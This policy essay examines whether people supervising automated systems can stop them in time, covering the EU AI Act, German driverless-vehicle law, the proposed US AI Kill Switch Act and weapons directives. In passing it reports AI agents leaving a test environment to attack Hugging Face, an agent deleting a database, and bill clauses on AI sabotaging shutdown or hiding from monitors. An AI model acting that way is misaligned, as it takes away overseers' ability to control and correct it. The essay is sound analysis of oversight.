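Supervisors who are trained only to distrust a machine can end up stopping it when it is working properly. More frequent overrides help only if people make them in the right cases. The European Union paper also reports experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI was designed to be fair and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

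Overriding a machine indiscriminately does a lot of damage when the machine is usually right. Suppose a machine gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a supervisor reverses 20% of its decisions, whether right or wrong. The supervisor will correct one of the five mistakes and spoil 19 good decisions, so the errors rise from five to 23.

A needless stop is often less harmful than a reversed decision, since a stopped robot arm can start again. The harm depends on the machine, as it does for automatic protection. In the Dutch experiment, one pilot who had been given unpredictable practice abandoned the take-off when the engine began to lose power, and the researchers had to repeat the run. That may have been good judgement or excessive caution, and we can't tell which from one case. Trainers should therefore include runs in which the machine behaves oddly but correctly, because if every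 drill contains a fault, recruits who take over every time will get a perfect score.

### Authority to stop without permission

Supervisors also need to know that their employer will accept a decision to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues list authority and willingness as separate conditions for intervening, along with skill and an understanding of the situation. A supervisor may have a working button and official permission to use it but still hesitate because the last person who used it faced consequences.

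Managers can take away their staff's authority to overrule a system, as Poland's employment offices show. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the power to change its decisions, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the European Union paper. Advisers were also overworked and had little training or guidance on when to overrule the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, staff targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

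These supervisors had time to think, but pressure from managers still stopped them. Someone with two seconds to act can't weigh up how a manager will react, so the employer has to make clear beforehand how it will respond to an intervention. Uber instead told operators to step in only if a collision was imminent, which left them less time to act because they had to wait until the danger was certain.

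The same model can be used to estimate the effect of a penalty. If danger is present once in a hundred times and a miss feels 99 times as bad as a false stop, the best possible watcher misses about 7% of dangers. If the threat of a reprimand makes a false stop feel ten times worse, misses rise to 23%. Real people shift their thresholds less than this, but in the same direction, and the employer can avoid the increase at no cost by not reprimanding people for false stops.

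A workable rule would let supervisors stop the machine without permission whenever they are in doubt, and protect them from punishment for stops made in good faith. Someone else should decide on the restart, so that the supervisor does not have to defend the stop to get the line moving again. Managers should still record needless stops, because they reveal confusing machine behaviour or gaps in training. AVSC similarly wants crews to document every unplanned intervention and raise safety concerns openly.

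Supervisors should practise with the real switch under realistic conditions. Summer Yue would have discovered in a two-minute drill that she couldn't stop her email agent from her phone. Drills also teach supervisors what the machine does after the stop, which matters for Tesla's "Stop in Lane" button or the 737's cutout switches. With practice, the movement becomes familiar, so supervisors don't have to search for the control in an emergency.

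### What a programme has to measure

To find out whether trained supervisors will stop the machine in time, a company needs to test them without warning and measure the share of dangerous failures they miss, the share of normal situations in which they stop the machine needlessly, and their response times. The hours they spent in class and the number who passed do not show this.

The miss rate and the needless-stop rate belong together, since a supervisor can improve either one by making the other worse. Imagine a supervisor who catches 70% of dangerous failures and needlessly stops the machine in 1% of normal situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, there are

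*0.01 × 999 / 0.7 ≈ 14*

needless stops for every failure caught. This supervisor does more good than harm only if an uncaught failure is more than 14 times as bad as a needless stop. That is easily true of a test car about to hit a pedestrian, but it may not be true of a program that sorts invoices.

Supervisors' own confidence is a poor substitute for these figures. In the programming experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases where they missed the defect. Feedback on their mistakes hardly changed this. Monitoring their activity wouldn't have helped much either, because people who found the defects spent more of their time not typing, presumably reading and thinking. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably separate success from failure.

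Good figures require many tests. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a company needs 59 tests without a single miss, because

*0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05*

Testing one driver 59 times, each time after two quiet hours in a simulator, would take 118 hours. Testing 59 drivers once each is more practical, but it measures the group and could hide a few people who miss far more than the rest. Individual scores are practical for people who monitor software agents or check X-ray images, because fake signals can be inserted into their normal work.

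The company should run the tests at different points in a shift, especially near the end, and include faults that supervisors have not practised. It should repeat the tests after several months to see how much skill has faded, and after major software changes, which may introduce new kinds of failure. If a supervisor does not respond, the company should count that as a miss rather than leave it out of the average response time.

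The slowest responses matter most. If one driver in twenty takes more than three seconds to start braking and the car needs another two to stop, a failure that leaves only four seconds will eventually injure someone. More practice might shorten the drivers' reaction time. If it doesn't bring the combined reaction and stopping time below four seconds, the company needs a slower car or automatic braking.

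## What laws and bills ask of the person at the switch

A company that tests its supervisors with unannounced failures does more than most AI laws require. Legislators tend to require a competent person and a way to stop the machine, but not a check that the person could stop it in time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest design rules for high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing (Annex III) and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The European Commission's *Article 14* (July 2026 text) requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. It lists five things the supervisor must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

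| Clause | What the supervisor must be able to do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state |

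Clause (b) is unusual because it incorporates a finding from psychology into law. But awareness alone is a weak protection, as the crashes among trained Volvo drivers showed. A developer might satisfy the clause with a warning in the manual, since the article does not require evidence that supervisors catch the system's mistakes.

Clause (d) works best for decisions that can wait. A recruiter can review an application after the system has rejected it, but nobody can reverse an email once an outsider has read it.

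The hardest requirement to meet in clause (e) is "in a safe state". The cutout switches on the 737 MAX left the stabiliser wherever MCAS had put it, so the switches alone did not meet this standard. Tesla's "Stop in Lane" button would also fail it whenever the car was in a lane for oncoming traffic.

Neither product has to meet Article 14 directly, however, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. The EU must still take the article into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act excludes military systems such as Patriot altogether. Article 14 covers a software agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not one that tidies an inbox.

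Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such independent check.

### How fast, on whose judgment, and what counts as safe

Article 14 contains no time limit. The same limit would make little sense for both a hiring program and an industrial robot, but the article also doesn't require developers to work out how quickly a person must be able to intervene in their own system. The best argument that it covers speed rests on the word "effectively", because a person who can't press the button in time does not oversee the machine effectively. A court or regulator could accept that argument, but developers can't yet be sure what evidence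 would satisfy them.

The article also does not specify what should prompt a stop, or what happens if the supervisor wants to stop and a manager disagrees. Perez points out that no public authority may use the built-in stop. Authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system, but the company's own staff decide whether to press the button.

As Perez also notes, the Act never defines a safe state. For an AI agent, what counts as safe depends on which part of the system someone halted and what they preserved. Developers have to assess their oversight measures in the technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use, so in practice each developer will write the first definition for its own system. They will do this before the system goes into service, when nobody has seen how it fails in daily use.

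### The supervisor's employer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The experience of Poland's employment offices showed why authority is important.

The article sets no minimum training requirement and no limit on shift length or on how many systems one person may watch. It leaves employers free to organise their own resources. The AVSC's voluntary guidance for test drivers is far more specific and covers two-person crews, breaks and closed-course tests.

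An organisation that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities "without undue delay". This duty suits a fault that shows up over days, such as a hiring program that keeps rejecting older applicants. Organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record interventions, investigators can see from them how long a supervisor took to respond, which is hard to establish in most of the robotaxi crashes.

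### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. *Article 113 entry into force and application* sets the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

The delay came partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The EU leaves much of the detail to *harmonised standards*, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC began drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the AI standards missed their original 2025 deadline. In October 2025, the two bodies adopted measures meant to finish the main ones by the end of 2026.

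According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules once the standards were available, and no later than December 2027 for Annex III. The final amendment has fixed dates, so the duties begin even if the standards are unfinished. Each company would then have to decide for itself what "effectively" means and defend its answer.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), David Manheim and Aidan Homewood observe that the Act assumes human oversight works, gives no evidence for this and leaves the standards bodies to define that oversight. They worry about what the standards will contain. If the standard only repeats the five abilities in more words, a company could comply and still have a supervisor who always intervenes too late.

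### Germany's technical supervisor

German law on driverless vehicles depends less on how fast the supervisor reacts. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allows vehicles without a driver in approved areas if a *technical supervisor* is available. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle during the journey and approve manoeuvres it proposes. They can work remotely and don't have to watch the drive continuously.

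The vehicle must put itself in a *minimal-risk state* when it reaches the limits of what it can handle, develops a technical fault or loses its radio link. This typically means stopping in the safest place it can reach with its hazard lights on. If the technical supervisor approves a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must refuse it and stop safely. Passengers can deactivate the vehicle too, and it must then enter a minimal-risk state.

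Under the German approach, a vehicle that has detected a problem stops if the technical supervisor does nothing. A high-risk system under Article 14 may keep running, because the article sets no rule for what happens when nobody presses the button. The German approach resembles the transition demand in UN Regulation No. 157, except that the German vehicle has no driver to hand over to.

The approach still depends on the vehicle recognising that something is wrong. A vehicle as slow to recognise an emergency as Uber's test car in Tempe would neither stop in time nor call its technical supervisor. German law deals with this danger by requiring the manufacturer to show, before approval, that the vehicle can drive safely by itself. A remote supervisor who isn't watching could not make up for a mistake in that approval.

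### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

These companies would have to be able to do four things: stop the system from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a *covered incident* to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill counts four kinds of event:

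- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million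 a day.

This process could end a continuing danger but would be too slow to prevent a sudden one. OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the bill had been law and had covered the attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for a department to intervene.

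A government can act faster than the bill's reporting deadline suggests. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company could comply only by withdrawing them from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the public model down. That is still 600 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, and it doesn't include the time officials spent deciding.

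The required capabilities could be more useful in an emergency than the power to give orders, because a company could use them on its own initiative. But the bill does not specify how quickly they must take effect. Microsoft's voluntary Responsible AI Standard goes further, according to Perez, by having developers describe how long it takes to turn off a feature everywhere. With a similar requirement in the department's rules, users would know how much damage a fast system could do before the stop reached it.

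The bill might not cover the attack that gave it much of its urgency. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", while the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill might still apply, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But it does not define "other structured testing", and a company might argue that it is not yet offering an unreleased model to anyone.

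In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won both chambers and will have Lieu in their House leadership. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, urged Democrats to take up the bill. But President Trump had said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

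### Seven binding rules among forty

Few laws elsewhere go as far as the bill would. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies for governing AI and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. Three of those concern a system that is already running.

Article 14 is in one of the three. Another is a South Korean law that lets the head of a central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads the power across the whole central government without setting up an institution to use it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system,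 and the authorities can also require a suspension.

The other four binding laws, from China, South Korea and California, target a service or its use. They can stop a company from offering a chatbot, for instance, without giving anyone a way to halt an agent in the middle of a task.

Perez's survey leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as traffic codes, so it omits Germany's technical supervisor and the trading rules that require a kill function. Legislators have more experience with stopping machines than the figure of seven suggests, but most of it is in laws about particular industries.

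Part of the difficulty with agents is that they have no single off switch. Perez lists six places where someone could halt one.

| What someone halts | What can go wrong | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Other software still carries out commands the agent has already issued | The model's provider |
| The agent's connections to other software | The agent's program tries again or finds another route | The company using the agent |
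| The server running the agent's program | The program starts again elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program keeps running | The model's provider |
| The processors | Export controls cover who may buy chips, not how they use them | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The electricity supply | Logs may be damaged | The utility or data centre |

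None of these stops can recall messages or reverse payments already made. Perez found no law in force that covers an agent's servers, processors or power supply, and none that coordinates a halt in several places at once. If a supervisor's button works in only one of those places, the task may continue even when the supervisor presses it in time.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons

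The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires them to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version dates from January 2023, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still treated it as the policy in force in a 2026 paper.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. In 2018 the US government told other countries that "appropriate" was a flexible term, and that judgment over the use of force did not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and at what a system may fire. Patriot's automatic mode left the crews in Iraq little room for such decisions.

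The directive does contain firmer requirements. Operators must have realistic training, controls they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, although the worst Patriot and Aegis errors occurred in air and missile defence.

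Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI, argues in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that the phrase is too vague for weapons that work at the speed of AI. An operator who only glances at a recommendation before authorising it could count as having exercised judgment. She imagines a naval officer whose screen shows an approaching attack boat and a confidence score of 94%. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the other 6%.

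### A five-second minimum before lethal force

Viteznik wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission needed it, and the longer ARI paper adds that they would have to notify Congress. Defences against incoming rockets, shells and missiles would be exempt, because the speed of those weapons limits the time to respond.

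The lower end of her range comes from an experiment in which Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people clips of traffic. Viteznik concludes that people need about three seconds for even minimal situation awareness and gain little after seven. Five seconds falls between these figures, but the experiment had no five-second clip, and estimates of speed kept improving well past seven seconds. Participants also only had to remember where some cars were, while an operator has to judge whether the computer has correctly identified the object on the screen. The experiment is good evidence that one second is too short, but it can't show that five is enough.

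The upper end is less well supported. Viteznik relies on research in which soldiers identified targets less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. Those soldiers were working from old information, whereas an operator who pauses to think can still have a live picture. The research therefore supports sending updates faster, but it is weak evidence for how long a person should take to decide.

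Viteznik's main example is the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. She says the crew had less than ten seconds, but the better-supported figure is about a minute. That is about twelve times her five-second minimum, and the crew still fired. She accepts that a five-second rule would not have fixed the problem and says only that it could make a fix possible.

The exemptions are a more serious problem because a rule based on the type of target relies on the machine's classification. The shots that hit the Tornado and the F-18 would probably both have been exempt as defence against incoming missiles. Legislators could narrow the gap by limiting the exemption to times and places where a commander expects missiles and few friendly aircraft, but the skies over Iraq in 2003 would not have qualified.

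### Enemy speed and real judgment

Viteznik concedes that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed. But she argues that American forces already work with delays in their data, and that even fast systems such as Aegis leave supervisors a few seconds.

How much the delay matters depends on the target. An attack boat moving at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds, which will seldom decide a battle at sea. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.25 kilometres in that time and may already have fired. The objection is strong for air combat but weak for most attacks on boats, vehicles and buildings, where the danger of killing the wrong people is often greater. A waiver handles this difference if commanders use it sparingly, but in a long war against a fast enemy they might renew it until it became the normal rule.

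The delay may not lead operators to exercise judgment. A weapon could wait five seconds and then fire unless someone objected, which leaves the operator on the loop. ARI says its rule would make human approval the default, but for that the law would need to require approval as well as a pause. If ten recommendations arrive at once and their five-second periods run in parallel, the operator also has only half a second for each on average.

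Even unlimited time does not guarantee scrutiny. Anthropic's paid testers could take as long as they liked over each request, and 86% of them let the dangerous command through. ARI agrees that, besides time, operators need training, a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. The five-second rule is best seen as a ban on the fastest rubber-stamping. It is worth having where a short delay does little harm, as long as nobody treats the five seconds as proof that a person made the decision.

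### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

A law that requires a stop button does not ensure that anyone will press it. Perez describes a death at a subway station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which met the legal requirements. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The riders needed no permission or training and had plenty of time. They had no duty to watch the escalator, however, so a paid supervisor should do better.

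In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that, on the evidence, people cannot reliably do the task these policies assign them. He also argues that the policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the person who failed to correct it.

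Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public, or a body answerable to it, would then review the agency's case. This process would be slow for low-stakes uses such as sorting email, but it fits uses in which an error could make someone lose their benefits or their liberty. A similar requirement would also have exposed Boeing's four-second assumption.

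Manheim and Homewood trace part of the problem to vocabulary. They use *control* for measures that prevent a failure, either by limiting the system in advance or by acting on it in real time, and *oversight* for measures that detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid them in future. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. For example, someone who reads an agent's logs each evening is overseeing it, but had no control over a nine-second deletion that morning.

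By these definitions, what Article 14 calls human oversight includes both oversight and control. Interpreting output and staying aware of bias are oversight, while the stop button is control. A company with strong oversight but weak control can sound compliant. Manheim and Homewood point out that some systems, such as fuel injection in a car engine, run too fast for any person to oversee in real time. Engineers control these by building in limits. Other systems are slow enough to oversee but too poorly understood, such as an AI that rewrites parts of a large program whose workings nobody fully remembers.

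Under the proposal, companies would have to record, for each risk, how the person is involved, what conditions the arrangement depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. They would also have to review it whenever the use changed. A car that relies on a passenger to take over, for example, loses that protection when it carries only children. These records won't speed up anyone's reactions, but the list of conditions is a natural place to state how long the person has to respond. Companies would then see before an accident if a supervisor couldn't respond in time.

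### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as its supervisor, can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This shields the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a surprised crew to fly by hand.

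The Tempe crash fits her description in part. Rafaela Vasquez bears some responsibility for not watching the road, but the criminal case did not extend to the company that had left her alone in the car. The officer whose order led to the loss of the F-18 is a clearer example, because the controls did little to show that a routine command would be lethal.

Laws still have reasons to name a responsible person. Someone who must answer for a system has a reason to refuse to run it when it is unsafe, and victims and investigators need somebody who can explain what happened. Manheim and Homewood note that the law sometimes requires a person to be accountable as well as involved. If nobody is accountable, each participant can blame another, or the machine.

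It is difficult to match blame to control. A supervisor can fairly be held responsible for watching the road and staying off the phone, but not for a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact. Managers should answer for the staffing they chose, and engineers for the warning they chose. German law moves part of the cost away from the supervisor by requiring a driverless vehicle's owner to carry liability insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. American trading rules require the chief executive to certify the firm's automatic controls each year. Under a similar rule for test cars, an executive would have had to sign off on Uber's decision to cut the crew from two people to one.
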